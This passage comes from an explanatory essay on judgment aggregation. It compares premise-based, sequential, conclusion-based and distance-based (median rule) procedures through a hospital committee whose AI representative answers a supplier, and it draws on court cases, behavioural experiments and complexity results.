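- If Φₜ₋₁ entails neither, the committee adopts the majority view.

The result is always consistent, because the committee never accepts anything that contradicts what it has already accepted. The premise-based procedure is the special case in which the committee considers all the premises first.

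The hospital's votes give three different results, depending on the order.

| Order | The committee's position | Overridden majority |
|---|---|---|
| *p* and *q* first, then *r* | Accurate, affordable, buy | 5 to 2 against buying |
| *p* and *r* first, then *q* | Accurate, not affordable, do not buy | 4 to 3 for "affordable" |
| *q* and *r* first, then *p* | Affordable, not accurate, do not buy | 5 to 2 for "accurate" |

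In the order *p*, *r*, *q*, the committee first accepts that the system is accurate. This doesn't settle whether to buy it, so the committee follows the majority and decides not to. Under the purchasing rule, it must then judge the system too expensive. Swapping the first two propositions in any of these orders doesn't change the result, because the committee always overrides the majority on the last one.

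A process is path-dependent if its result varies with the order of the questions. All three results come from the same judgments by the hospital committee's members, but depending on the result, the supplier would learn that it had made a sale, that it should lower its price, or that it should build a better product.

List proves that a group can reach opposite answers on some proposition by taking the questions in different orders if and only if its starting views, here the majority judgments, are inconsistent. The order therefore matters only when the committee has to override some majority anyway. List also derives an impossibility result from his theorem with Pettit. If a group gives its members equal weight, counts votes in the same way on every proposition, and always reaches a complete position by taking questions in sequence, the order will affect the result on some profiles.

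His main example, adapted from Pettit, is a government of three members who all oppose higher taxes. Each member wants to spend more on a different two of education, health care and defence, so a majority supports each increase. They all agree that the three increases together would require higher taxes. If the government first rules out a tax rise and then approves more money for education and health care, it must refuse the increase for defence. If it takes the spending questions first, it approves all three increases and then has to raise taxes, against the wishes of every member. Someone who cares mainly about defence would therefore want the tax question to come last.

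Path dependence can also affect one person. List imagines someone who finds it plausible that young people should be free to plan their own lives, and that this freedom rules out compulsory national service. The same person also finds it plausible that national service reduces crime, and that this would justify it. Whether the person concludes that national service is wrong or right depends on whether they consider freedom or crime first. Gold and List (2004), in *Framing as Path Dependence*, use the same model to explain framing effects, in which people choose differently depending on how a problem is presented. A person can escape path dependence by becoming fully consistent, but a committee may remain path-dependent even if all its members are fully consistent.

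Whoever sets the order of the questions may therefore be able to choose the result. If an AI representative applies the sequential rule to questions as they arrive, that person could be an outsider. A supplier who asks about accuracy and cost before asking about the purchase secures a sale. A regulator who happens to ask about the cost and the purchase first commits the committee to the view that the system is inaccurate, which only two members hold. Path dependence can also give members a reason to misreport their views on early questions to influence later ones.

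Whether this is a fault depends on what the order represents. List notes that the order can reflect a real difference in status, such as that between a constitutional principle and an ordinary law. In his earlier paper he considers the rule most plausible when the order follows the logical or evidential priority of the propositions, or when a group has to honour the past because of precedent, its credibility or the drawbacks of reversing itself. The order in which a supplier's emails arrive reflects neither status nor logical or evidential priority, but once the committee has answered them, its credibility may depend on keeping to its answers.

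### Who decides what counts as a reason

List and Pettit themselves raise an objection to putting reasons first: the propositions that should serve as premises carry "no independent mark of priority". One member may be surest about the accuracy and the price, and validly infer that the hospital should buy. Another may be surest that the purchase would be a mistake, and just as validly infer that something must be wrong with the accuracy or the price.

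For the hospital, accuracy and affordability are the only pair of premises that meets the requirement of logical independence. Accuracy and the purchase cannot be the two premises, because the purchasing rule excludes one combination of answers, that the system is inaccurate and the hospital should buy it. The rule likewise excludes the combination that the system is unaffordable and the hospital should buy it, so affordability and the purchase cannot be the premises either.

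This depends on keeping the purchasing rule fixed. If the members vote on that rule as well, two sets of three premises pass the test. The first is accuracy, affordability and the rule, which leads to the purchase. The second is accuracy, affordability and the purchase. Using the second set, the committee would judge the system accurate and affordable, refuse to buy it, and infer that it rejects its own purchasing rule, which all seven members accept. Logic alone does not exclude the second set, so either the committee or the hospital that appointed it has to decide to settle the rule before the purchase.

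Dietrich and List show that a group whose members disagree about such a link can add it to the agenda as another issue, with each version that someone defends as a possible value. The group may settle this issue by a different method from the others. In their example of the economic forecasters, the panel could average its estimates of productivity and employment but choose the equation that most members favour. For yes-or-no questions, though, making the link a premise carries the risk, described earlier, that the procedure will override a unanimous view on the decision.

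A committee cannot settle all of this by voting, because it would first need a procedure for voting on procedures. Pettit accepts that some of a group's procedures must rest on the fact that members could contest them but do not. This is a reasonable basis for a rule that everyone knew before the votes, but a weak one for premises that an AI system chooses on its own and that members discover only from the result.

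### Members who agree for different reasons

Members may accept the same premise on different grounds. Pettit argues that the procedure can work even if they share no reasons, because a group's past judgments can serve as premises however its members arrived at them. The party's members may have had different motives for promising not to raise taxes, but the promise still limits what the party can consistently say in September.

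The reply works as long as nobody asks why the committee accepts each reason. Suppose the committee considers the system accurate if either a published trial or the hospital's own pilot study shows it. Of the five members who accept *p*, three rely only on the trial and two only on the pilot. The other two members trust neither. A direct vote on accuracy passes 5 to 2. But if the committee votes on the two studies and derives the answer, the trial fails 4 to 3 and the pilot fails 5 to 2, so the committee must judge the system inaccurate and refuse to buy it.

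The same individual judgments can therefore lead the committee to opposite decisions, depending on how far back in its reasoning it votes. A committee that votes directly on accuracy can defend the purchase to a supplier, but it has no agreed answer for a regulator who asks which study convinced it. If it expects that question, it should vote on the studies and accept the decision that follows from those votes.

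### Systems with no clear starting point

In some agendas, no proposition is plainly a reason for the others. In the economic forecasters' equation, for example, any two of the three figures determine the third.

| Figures set by the median | Derived figure | Median of the experts' own estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity and employment | GDP of 2,756 billion euros | 2,900 billion euros |
| Productivity and GDP | Employment of about 27.4 million | 26 million |
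| Employment and GDP | Productivity of about 112,000 euros | 106,000 euros |

One can argue that productivity and employment should be settled first because they produce GDP. But productivity here means GDP per worker, so one can equally argue that it should be derived from GDP and employment. A committee could sensibly start with the quantities it has the best evidence about, but its members may dispute that policy too.

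Even this is harder with rankings, because in Condorcet's cycle none of the majority preferences is a reason for another. If the committee first settles *x* against *y* and *y* against *z*, then derives the third comparison, *x* ranks first. Starting with a different pair of comparisons puts *y* or *z* first instead. The only defence of the result is then that the committee settled certain comparisons first and should stick to them. When no order is better justified than another, the argument that a decision should rest on its reasons doesn't favour the premise-based procedure over a method that treats all the propositions alike.

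### What an AI representative would need

An AI representative that follows this procedure needs a record of the committee's reasons. For each proposition, it should include the exact wording, the date, the vote, and whether the committee voted on the proposition or derived it. The wording matters because "affordable" means little without a price. If the supplier offers a discount, the committee faces a new question about the new price, and its answer need not contradict its earlier one.

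The record has to separate votes from derived conclusions because reversing a vote can undermine the conclusions that depend on it. If the members reverse their view on affordability, the decision to buy loses its support, and so does everything derived from it, such as a commitment to train staff on the new system. When someone asks a question, the representative can check whether the record already entails an answer. If it does not, the representative should refer the question to the members, since a guess would bind them later.

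The committee also has to fix the premises and their order before the representative sees the members' judgments. If the representative knew the hospital's votes and could choose the order, it could reach any of the three positions in the table and give a valid argument for each. The members should vote on accuracy and affordability before the representative answers the supplier's first question, so that the supplier cannot set the order.

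Finally, the committee needs a rule for reopening old commitments. Pettit allows a party to revoke an earlier judgment occasionally but not routinely, and he accepts a change of mind as a legitimate justification to offer those who relied on the party's word. List and Pettit suggest a model for such a rule when they discuss giving one person the power to resolve a group's contradictions. That power could be provisional, with a right of appeal if a certain number of members think the person has used it badly.

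The hard part is deciding what justifies an appeal. A new trial of the diagnostic system clearly would. Dislike of the result is a harder case, because a conclusion that five of seven members reject may mean that one of the premises is wrong. But if dislike were always enough, those five members could reopen the question of cost whenever the reasons led to a purchase, and a single changed vote on affordability would then stop the purchase.

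The committee could review the premises once, after the representative has derived the decision but before it tells the supplier anything. After that, the committee would reopen a premise only for new evidence or a change in the facts, and the representative would have to tell the supplier which earlier answer no longer holds.

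## Voting on the decision and leaving the reasons open

Under the conclusion-based procedure, members vote only on the decision, and the committee takes no position on the reasons for it. The hospital committee votes 5 to 2 against buying the diagnostic system, so its AI representative declines the supplier's offer. Under the premise-based procedure, the representative would have accepted.

### What the committee commits itself to

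The committee's judgment set now contains one proposition, "not *r*". It is consistent but incomplete, because the committee neither accepts nor rejects *p* or *q*. In *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, List describes this as shrinking the "public agenda", the set of propositions that a group decides collectively. If only the purchase is on that agenda, majority voting satisfies every requirement of his theorem with Pettit. The members' reasons still influence their votes but remain private.

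Under the purchasing rule, if the hospital should not buy the system, then the system cannot be both accurate and affordable, and all five opponents accept this. The representative can therefore also tell the supplier that the system fails at least one criterion, but not which one.

The representative has to be careful with compliments when it emails a refusal. If it adds that the committee considers the system accurate, it implies that the committee refused the system because it is too expensive, which commits the committee to a reason it never adopted.

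The choice between the two procedures matters only when they lead to different decisions. For the hospital's seven members, this happens in 2,940 of the 16,384 possible profiles, or about 18 per cent. According to List, the share approaches 25 per cent as the group grows. In real votes, the procedures may conflict much more often. If each member independently has a 60 per cent chance of accepting each condition, each has a 36 per cent chance of accepting both, so in a large committee a majority will almost certainly accept each condition while a majority rejects the purchase. If each member is more likely than not to reject one particular condition, such as affordability, the two procedures will almost always lead to the same decision in large groups.

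### Agreeing on what to do without agreeing why

Christian List contrasts two ideals of collective decision-making. On the "minimal liberal" account, a group should decide only what to do and leave the reasons to its members. On the "comprehensive deliberative" account, the group should also decide on its reasons and keep them coherent. He calls minimal liberal decisions "incompletely theorized", a phrase he takes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Sunstein applied the phrase only to judicial decisions, and favours public deliberation in politics.

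List's example is a legislature whose members all want to protect a natural habitat, a third for scientific reasons, a third for religious reasons and a third for economic reasons. Any one of these reasons would be enough to justify protection, but each would lose a vote by two to one. If the legislators voted on the reasons, they would leave the habitat unprotected even though they all want to protect it. An official reason could also drive away supporters. An atheist environmentalist who would gladly vote to protect the habitat might object to a declaration that doing so honours God's creation.

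List and Pettit's workplace-safety example has three conditions for giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. The example is just as awkward for the premise-based procedure.

| Question | Employee 1 | Employee 2 | Employee 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the danger serious? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Would the guard work? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can the employees bear the loss of pay? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
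| Should they give up the pay rise? | No | No | No | No, unanimously |

If the three employees voted on the reasons, they would all have to pay for something that none of them thinks is worth the money. They own the company and bear the cost themselves, so they don't owe an outsider a justification that could outweigh their unanimous refusal.

A defender of the premise-based procedure can reply that each refusal rests on a judgment that the other two employees think is mistaken. This reply has some force when the judgment is about the danger or the guard, which are matters of fact. It has less force for the third reason, because the other two employees cannot easily judge what loss of pay employee 3 can bear.

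People may also be surer of a decision than of any reason for it. Kornhauser and Sager imagine a vote on easing restrictions on abortion. One third opposes the change, one third supports it on grounds of equality, and one third supports it on grounds of personal autonomy. Each ground would lose a vote two to one, but the supporters may be more certain that the present law is unjust than that either principle explains why. Kornhauser and Sager argue that this shared judgment is itself the group's reason for changing the law. They make a similar point about factual questions, where someone's experience may justify more confidence in a decision than the separate findings do.

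A clinician on the hospital committee might likewise feel sure that the purchase would go badly and not know which condition fails. But the hospital's rule does not allow a refusal based on a hunch. Kornhauser and Sager accept that legal doctrine limits courts in the same way, because it fixes which issues can justify a judgment. Their argument therefore supports the conclusion-based procedure more strongly for groups that can choose their own grounds than for courts or the hospital committee.

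The argument from accountability applies to the hospital more directly. Kornhauser and Sager describe a legislator, most of whose constituents want a law but disagree about why. If she voted against it because no single reason had majority support, she would be acting against what most of them want. Similarly, if the hospital bought the system, five of the seven committee members would have to answer to their colleagues for a purchase they had each judged wrong.

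### How courts count their votes

According to Nash's *A context-sensitive voting protocol paradigm for multimember courts*, American judges have traditionally voted on outcomes. They sometimes vote issue by issue instead, usually without acknowledging the choice, and judges in the same case may use different methods.

Rogers (1991), in *I Vote This Way Because I'm Wrong*, looked at about 150 US Supreme Court cases in which a justice could have deferred to the majority on one issue and so voted for the opposite result, but none did. He found six other cases in which a justice apparently had, but considered none of them an adequate precedent for Justice White's vote in *Pennsylvania v. Union Gas* (1989), a case about whether a company could make a state share the cost of an environmental clean-up.

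| Justices | Does the statute allow the suit? | Does the Constitution permit it? | Can the state be liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brennan and three others | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| White | No | Yes | No |
| Scalia | Yes | No | No |
| Rehnquist and two others | No | No | No |
| Majority | Yes, 5 to 4 | Yes, 5 to 4 | No, 5 to 4 |

White argued for six pages against the majority's reading of the statute, then accepted it and cast the deciding vote for liability. Scalia was outvoted on the constitutional question but did not defer to the majority. Neither explained his choice to defer or not, although White's decided the case. Rogers concludes that justices should not vote against their own stated analysis, because doing so makes the law less determinate.

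Judges on a federal appeals court later argued openly about this choice. *Wild voting paradox case in the 3rd Circuit*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, describes an antitrust suit in which the plaintiff had to win on two issues. It won each by two to one, but only Judge Fuentes thought it should win on both. Judge Ambro had concluded that it lacked standing to sue, but he accepted his colleagues' view on that issue and voted for the plaintiff, because he thought a court's reasons should support its judgment. Judge Greenberg objected that two of the three judges, left to their own views, would have ruled for the defendant.

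The legal scholars David Post and Steven Salop, whose work the post recounts, argued that voting on outcomes leaves lower courts without guidance. The usual American practice reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In the model of US appellate courts by Parameswaran, Cameron and Kornhauser (2019), judges first decide who wins, and the judges in the majority then settle what the opinion says. The rule in that opinion binds later cases only if a majority of the whole court endorses it, so a decision can stand without setting a binding rule.

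Kornhauser and Sager propose that judges explicitly choose their voting method in a "metavote". The judges would first discuss whether the outcome or the reasoning matters more, whether the issues are independent, and how serious the consequences are. They would also consider the management of their own court and the courts below it. Nash agrees that the method should depend on the context, but objects that judges may disagree about these factors too, and prefers clearer rules.

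A committee that wants its members to choose a procedure on its merits should hold the metavote before they reveal their judgments. If the hospital committee votes after everyone knows the seven judgment sets, the five opponents of the purchase can choose the procedure that blocks it. On the antitrust panel, Fuentes and Greenberg each favoured the method that produced the result they wanted, and only Ambro chose a method that went against his own view of who should win.

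### Which procedure people choose

Experiments suggest that many people have no settled preference between the procedures. In *How Do Individuals Solve the Doctrinal Paradox in Collective Decisions?*, Bonnefon gave 1,092 people a case in which seven administrators had to decide whether an employee fitted a new position. Four thought the employee met the first criterion and four thought the employee met the second, but only two thought the employee met both. Participants read about the two ways of voting and rated which they agreed with more.

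Each participant saw one of four versions. The position was either coveted or one that nobody wanted. The criteria were either compatible (young and trilingual) or hard to combine (young and very experienced in managing teams).

| Position | Compatible criteria | Criteria hard to combine |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody wants it | 35% | 42% |
| Much coveted | 50% | 52% |

The percentages give the share of participants who strictly preferred voting on each criterion. The rest either preferred voting on the decision or were indifferent. Participants tended to prefer the method that gave the employee the good job or spared them the bad one. Their preferences depended much more on how simple they found each method than on either manipulation, and on average they found a single vote on the decision simpler.

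A follow-up, *Behavioral evidence for framing effects in the resolution of the doctrinal paradox* (Bonnefon, 2009), showed that the same people would switch methods when the wording changed. In the first experiment, 260 participants saw experts' votes on whether an employee was "competent" and "motivated". Again, each description had four votes out of seven, and only two experts accepted both. Sixty-one per cent of participants concluded that the employee was competent and motivated, which is the result of voting on each description separately. When they later saw the same pattern of votes for "incompetent" and "unmotivated", only 45 per cent concluded that the employee was both.

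In the second experiment, with 244 other people, the question was whether the employee met at least one of the two descriptions. Of these participants, 57 per cent followed the vote on the decision when the wording was positive, and 44 per cent did when it was negative. All participants saw the positive version first, so the order may have contributed to the change.

Bonnefon (2011), in *The Doctrinal Paradox, a New Challenge for Behavioral Psychologists*, suggests that people choose the procedure that best avoids the mistake they fear most, such as wrongly denying that someone is competent. That would be a sensible strategy, but he leaves open whether people adopt it deliberately. In his pilot work, many people could not apply the premise-based procedure correctly when asked to.

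People's first choice may also differ from what satisfies them in practice. Bonnefon cites research in which juries that settled the facts before turning to the verdict seemed to work more carefully and were more satisfied. His own participants judged other people's votes and did not have to defend the result, so his experiments are weak evidence of what a committee would prefer after its first difficult exchange with a supplier. They do show that a committee should word its metavote neutrally.

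### Follow-up questions and the next case

The supplier would naturally respond to the refusal by asking what was wrong, or whether a discount would help. The committee has adopted no position that answers either question. List calls the ability to justify one's actions with reasons "conversability", and the coherence of one's judgments across issues and over time "integrity". In his argument from group agency, Pettit holds that any group that acts as one agent must have both.

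The representative can answer the supplier by reporting the members' reasons without adopting any of them. It can say that five members opposed the purchase, three only because of cost and two only because of accuracy. This is more useful to the supplier than a single official reason. Either a discount that satisfied two of the three members concerned about cost or new evidence that satisfied both members who doubt the accuracy would produce a 4 to 3 majority for buying. These are predictions about votes, so the representative should put any new offer to the members before promising anything.

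A shrewd supplier will work out from this report that five members consider the system accurate and four consider it affordable, and may claim that the committee found both criteria met. The representative can reply that the committee never voted on the criteria separately, and that each member applied the purchasing rule to their own findings. This reply is consistent, unlike the three majority answers the supplier could otherwise have received. It may still not satisfy a regulator who has to check that the hospital applied its stated criteria, because two incompatible sets of objections are not a finding.

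Later decisions can bring the contradiction back. Suppose the committee has refused to buy the system. A richer hospital then asks whether to recommend it, which depends only on its accuracy, and the finance office asks whether the price fits the budget. If the committee decides each matter by majority, it will recommend the system as accurate and confirm that it is affordable, which contradicts its refusal to buy. List's solution of a smaller agenda works only if the propositions on it are unconnected, and reporting members' reasons does not remove the connections between them.

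Defenders of the procedure can reply with an example from Kornhauser and Sager, in which a legislature passes one law that makes sense only if *A* is true and *B* is false, another only if both are false, and a third only if both are true. Voting on reasons would justify these laws only if the legislature kept its reasons consistent across its whole programme, and Kornhauser and Sager consider that demand impractical and unattractive in a democracy. The reply is persuasive for a legislature that passes hundreds of laws, but much less so for seven people applying one purchasing rule to a handful of related questions.

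Court practice suggests that shared reasons are worth recording. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Another Voting Paradox Case (Pork Division)* describes a Supreme Court ruling on California's restrictions on pork sales whose outcome conflicts with the doctrines the Court adopted. When the state later opposed another challenge to the same law, the California Department of Justice's *Brief in Opposition* (2025) could still cite the justices' unanimous rejection of one theory. The hospital committee's members share no such view on accuracy or cost, so when a related question arrives, their representative should send it to them with the earlier refusal and point out which combinations of answers would contradict that refusal.

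## Choosing the consistent position closest to the members' views

Settling the reasons first led the hospital committee to a purchase that five of its seven members oppose. Its AI representative had no official reason to give the supplier when the committee voted only on the purchase. A distance-based procedure adopts the consistent set of judgments closest to the members' own. This gives the representative an answer to every question without requiring the committee to mark some propositions as reasons.

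### A method for conflicting databases

The idea comes from belief merging, a field of computer science that combines conflicting sources of information, such as the patient records of different hospital units, into one consistent set of statements. Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2017) give an example in *An Introduction to Belief Merging and its Links with Judgment Aggregation*. One source states that *a* is true and that *b* implies *c*, a second states that *a* and *b* are true, and a third states that *a* is false. The sources conflict only over *a*, so a merging method can follow the majority on *a* and keep everything else. The merged set then implies *c*, which no single source implies.

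Some early methods kept as many statements as possible without contradiction, regardless of how many sources supported each one. *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* gives the example of four medical experts, three of whom consider a vaccine effective while the fourth does not. Such a method cannot choose between the two views. Later methods measure how far each possible result is from each source, and allow only results that satisfy fixed rules called integrity constraints, such as the hospital's purchasing rule.

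Endriss, Grandi and Porello (2014), in *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation*, trace the use of distances in judgment aggregation to a 2006 paper by Gabriella Pigozzi. John Kemeny had proposed the same approach for rankings in 1959.

### The smallest total disagreement

The Hamming distance between two judgment sets, written d(*J*, *J′*), is the number of propositions on which they differ, counting a proposition and its negation as one. If the members hold the judgment sets *J*₁, *J*₂, …, *J*ₙ, the committee adopts the complete and consistent judgment set *J* that minimises

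d(*J*, *J*₁) + d(*J*, *J*₂) + … + d(*J*, *J*ₙ).

One hospital committee member wants to buy the system, and another thinks it is accurate but too expensive. They agree on *p* and differ on *q* and *r*, so the distance between their positions is 2. The table compares the four positions that the purchasing rule allows.

| Possible position | Two members who would buy | Three who object to the cost | Two who object to the accuracy | Total |
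|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, affordable, buy | 2 × 0 | 3 × 2 | 2 × 2 | 10 |
| Accurate, not affordable, do not buy | 2 × 2 | 3 × 0 | 2 × 2 | 8 |
| Not accurate, affordable, do not buy | 2 × 2 | 3 × 2 | 2 × 0 | 10 |
| Not accurate, not affordable, do not buy | 2 × 3 | 3 × 1 | 2 × 1 | 11 |

The second position has the smallest total. The representative therefore tells the supplier that the system is accurate, that the hospital cannot afford it, and that the hospital will not buy it. This overrides only the 4-to-3 majority that considered the system affordable.

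These totals follow from the vote margins. The three majority judgments, which contradict each other, have a total distance of 7, because members cast two, three and two votes against them. Overriding a majority adds its margin to that total: 3 for accuracy, 1 for affordability and 3 for the purchase. Minimising disagreement, which economists call the median rule, therefore means choosing the consistent position with the most votes in total across the propositions.

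### Why the closest position is attractive

Because the distance-based procedure treats all propositions alike, it also works when none of them is plainly a reason for the others. Suppose three of seven members rank three options *x*, *y*, *z*, two rank them *y*, *z*, *x*, and two rank them *z*, *x*, *y*. Majorities prefer *x* to *y* by 5 to 2, *y* to *z* by 5 to 2, and *z* to *x* by 4 to 3. Under the premise-based procedure, the winner depends on which comparisons the committee settles first. The distance-based procedure overrides the narrowest majority, which prefers *z* to *x*, and ranks *x* first.

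Nehring and Pivato (2013), in *Majority rule in the absence of a majority*, argue that smaller majorities should yield to larger ones. This principle settles the hospital's case, because the committee can keep both 5 to 2 votes by giving up the 4 to 3 vote.

The principle doesn't settle every case, since a committee may have to choose between one large majority and several smaller ones. In *The median rule in judgement aggregation* (Nehring and Pivato, 2018), the two economists argue for adding up the votes. They prove that, under certain technical conditions, only the median rule satisfies three requirements:

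- Ensemble supermajority efficiency: the principle about larger and smaller majorities also holds when several problems of the same kind are taken together.
- Reinforcement: if two separate groups reach the same position, they also reach it when they combine.
- Continuity: the result is robust to small changes in the distribution of members' views.

Nehring and Pivato also interpret a member's distance from the group's position as the "burden of compromise" on that member. Four members each have to accept two judgments they disagree with if the hospital refuses the system because of its cost, compared with five members if it buys the system.

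The procedure also has a property called majority preservation. *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules and their properties* (Lang, Pigozzi and colleagues, 2015) defines this as returning the majority judgments whenever they are consistent, and adding judgments only where a tied vote leaves a question open. The hospital committee's majorities are consistent in about 82 per cent of its possible profiles, and in those cases the representative can report the majority view on every question. The premise-based procedure does the same when the premises settle everything else, so this advantage is mainly over the other distance-based rules discussed below.

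Grandi (2018), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, turns the earlier condition for conflicting majorities into a test of the rule that connects the propositions. An odd-sized committee's majorities are always consistent if and only if this rule is equivalent to a list of "or" statements with at most two parts each. The hospital's rule fails because it requires a purchase whenever the system is both accurate and affordable, and this requirement has three parts: the system is inaccurate, or the hospital cannot afford it, or the hospital buys it. If the hospital treated accuracy and affordability as necessary but not sufficient for a purchase, the majorities could never conflict. The committee could then consistently decline a system that it considers accurate and affordable, though its two criteria would not explain why.

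### Ties in small committees

The procedure does not always select a single position. In the contract case, the four consistent positions have total distances of 4, 4, 4 and 5 from the three judges' votes. Holding the defendant liable, finding no breach, and finding no valid contract are therefore equally close to the judges' views.

Nehring and Pivato note that the median rule generically selects one position, but it may not do so for a small committee. Of the 2,940 profiles in which the hospital committee's majorities conflict, 2,310, or about 79 per cent, end in a tie. In 1,540 of these ties, the tied positions differ on whether to buy the system. With seven voters, every margin is 1, 3, 5 or 7, so two majorities often have the same margin. The hospital's actual votes are one of the more favourable cases because they have a single narrowest majority.

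The committee therefore needs a tie-breaking rule before it votes, such as following the majority on the purchase. In the contract case, the equivalent rule would clear the defendant but leave two possible reasons, so the court would need a second rule or further discussion. If an AI representative broke the tie itself, it would be choosing the court's reason.

### What the committee counts

The result also depends on which propositions the committee counts. If it measures disagreement only on accuracy and affordability, the totals for the four positions in the table become 5, 6, 8 and 9. The first position then has the smallest total, so the hospital buys the system.

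Conal Duddy and Ashley Piggins gave a serious argument for counting this way in 2012, when they objected that the Hamming distance counts some disagreements twice. A member who wants to buy the system and one who thinks it is accurate but too expensive disagree about the purchase only because they disagree about the cost. Duddy and Piggins proposed measuring the distance between two judgment sets by the smallest number of logically coherent changes that turn one into the other. On the hospital's agenda, this gives the same distances as counting only *p* and *q*, so correcting the double counting reverses the decision.

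On other agendas, their correction can violate majority preservation. Lang and colleagues describe eleven voters whose majority judgments are consistent, on an agenda where any two different judgment sets are one coherent change apart. The rule therefore adopts the most common judgment set, which only three voters hold, and overrides a majority judgment.

Whether to count the purchase depends on what the committee wants from the procedure. Nehring and Pivato distinguish between finding a compromise among the members' views and finding the position an impartial observer would consider best supported. Counting the purchase makes sense for a compromise, because the members have to live with the decision as well as the reasons. An impartial observer has less reason to count it, since each member's vote on the purchase follows from that member's other two votes.

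A committee can also give propositions different weights. Nehring and Pivato say it would seem "quite arbitrary" to weight premises and conclusions equally, and they extend their theory to unequal weights. If accuracy and affordability each have a weight of 1, the hospital buys the system if the purchase has a weight below one third and refuses if the weight is above one third. A weight of zero gives the premise-based result. Equal weights give the purchase a weight of 1, well inside the range that leads to a refusal, but someone still has to justify choosing a weight in that range.

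Whoever writes the agenda can change the weights without appearing to. If the hospital's agenda contained four equivalent statements that the system is affordable, overriding all of them would add 4 to the total. Overriding either of the other majorities would add only 3, so the representative would no longer call the system too expensive. Under this procedure, the committee doesn't need a list of privileged reasons, but it still has to agree on which propositions to include and how much each one counts.

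### Answers that depend on other questions

The distance-based procedure violates independence. Suppose the three members who object only to the cost decide that the system is also inaccurate. Nobody has changed their vote on affordability or on the purchase, but the majority judgments are now consistent with each other: the system is inaccurate but affordable, and the hospital should not buy it. The committee's view of the cost has changed from "not affordable" to "affordable" because three members changed their minds about accuracy.

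Endriss and colleagues explain that the procedure relies on the idea that a group should use the connections between propositions. That is a reasonable defence of the method, but it is hard to offer to a supplier that has already cut its price because the hospital said the system was too expensive. Giving up independence can also tempt members to misreport their views.

Adding questions to the agenda creates a similar problem. If the supplier asks about accuracy and cost before the purchase is on the agenda, the representative gives the majority's answer to both. Once the purchase is added, the distance-based procedure requires the representative to take back its answer about the cost. Treating the earlier answers as fixed would turn the procedure into the sequential priority rule.

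The committee should therefore settle the whole agenda, including the decision, before the representative answers anything. This is possible for a single purchase, but much harder for a representative that answers unforeseen questions for years.

### Closely related rules

Other rules measure disagreement differently or search among different positions.

| Rule | Result for the hospital |
|---|---|
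| Smallest total Hamming distance | Accurate, not affordable, do not buy |
| Smallest number of coherent changes | Accurate, affordable, buy |
| Any difference between two judgment sets counts as 1 | Accurate, not affordable, do not buy |
| Smallest distance from the most dissatisfied member (minimax) | Three-way tie |
| Accept majorities from largest to smallest, skipping any that contradict earlier ones (ranked agenda) | Accurate, not affordable, do not buy |
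| Position of the most representative member | Accurate, not affordable, do not buy |

Minimax protects the member who is furthest from the result, but it ignores how many members hold each view. Suppose five of seven members accept all three propositions and two reject all three. Buying the system would leave those two members at a distance of 3. Under minimax, the representative therefore rejects the purchase and judges the system either inaccurate or unaffordable, but not both, a position no member holds. *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation* (2021) studies rules that try to spread disagreement more evenly. They may suit a committee whose members need to keep working together, but the supplier would find the rejection in this example hard to understand.

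The distance-based procedure can override even a unanimous view, as Lang and colleagues report. In a committee of three, overriding a unanimous view adds 3 to the total distance, and overriding a majority of 2 to 1 adds 1. The procedure therefore drops a unanimous view if the committee could keep it only by overriding four such majorities. This cannot happen on the hospital's agenda, because a unanimous view on any of its three propositions leaves the majorities consistent. A committee with a larger agenda may prefer the ranked agenda rule, which always keeps unanimous views but may override several majorities to keep one that is slightly larger. In Lang and colleagues' 17-voter example, it overrides two majorities of 10 to 7 to keep one of 11 to 6, while the distance-based procedure overrides the 11 to 6 majority to keep the other two.

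Another option is to search only among the positions that members hold. *Binary Aggregation by Selection of the Most Representative Voters* (Endriss and Grandi, 2014) studies rules under which the committee adopts the judgment set of its most representative member. One version picks the member whose judgment set has the smallest total distance from the others'. This isn't a dictatorship, because the chosen member can change when the members' judgments change.

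This version selects one of the three hospital committee members who object only to the cost. It matches the distance-based procedure in every possible profile of the committee, because at least one member always holds each of the closest positions. *Graph Aggregation* (2016) describes a second version, which picks the member closest to the majority judgments. That version would not help the hospital, because all seven members differ from those judgments on exactly one proposition.

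Adopting a member's position ensures that at least one person can explain and defend all of it. The position never overrides a unanimous view, because the chosen member shares that view, and its total distance from the members' views is always less than twice the smallest possible total. But it can override majorities that do not conflict. If three members vote on three unconnected questions and each says no to a different one, every question passes by 2 to 1. No member said yes to all three, so the rule has to override one of these majorities.

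None of these rules guarantees a minority influence in proportion to its size. Suppose four members disagree with the other three on seven unconnected questions. The distance-based procedure adopts the majority's view on every question, for a total distance of 21. A proportional rule would let the minority decide three questions, which raises the total only to 24. Proportional rules are better known from elections that fill several seats. *Simulating Multiwinner Voting Rules in Judgment Aggregation* (2022) reproduces rules for these elections in a model that separates the constraints on members' judgments from the constraints on the group's result.

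Proportional influence is a reasonable aim when the seven questions are about which projects to fund. It makes less sense for questions of fact, because three members' share of the committee is no reason to accept their view of whether a device is accurate. The hospital's agenda also has only one decision, so there is little influence to divide.

### Running the rule in software

A person could work out the hospital's result by hand, but the number of possible positions can double with each new question. Thirty yes-or-no questions allow more than a billion combinations of answers. Endriss and colleagues proved that a computer can apply the premise-based procedure in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Their proof assumes that the premises are the basic propositions from which all the others are built.

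They also proved that the distance-based procedure is complete for a class of problems called Θ₂ᵖ, so it is as hard as any problem in that class. These problems can be solved in polynomial time given answers to a small number of questions in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find. Here, each question is whether any consistent position has a total distance of at most *K*, and repeatedly halving the range of possible values of *K* finds the smallest total. No known algorithm is fast for every large agenda, and *Hunting for Tractable Languages for Judgment Aggregation* (2018) looks for restricted kinds of agenda that make the calculation easier.

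In practice, the computation is often manageable. *SAT-based Judgment Aggregation* (Conati, Niskanen and Järvisalo, 2023) tested an open-source program on 405 real sets of rankings in which no option beat all the others by majority. With a limit of 30 minutes for each set, the program solved 385 under the distance-based procedure, most within two seconds, while an earlier program solved 37. Under minimax, the new program solved only 63. A committee with a few dozen connected questions is therefore more likely to struggle with ties and weights than with computing time.

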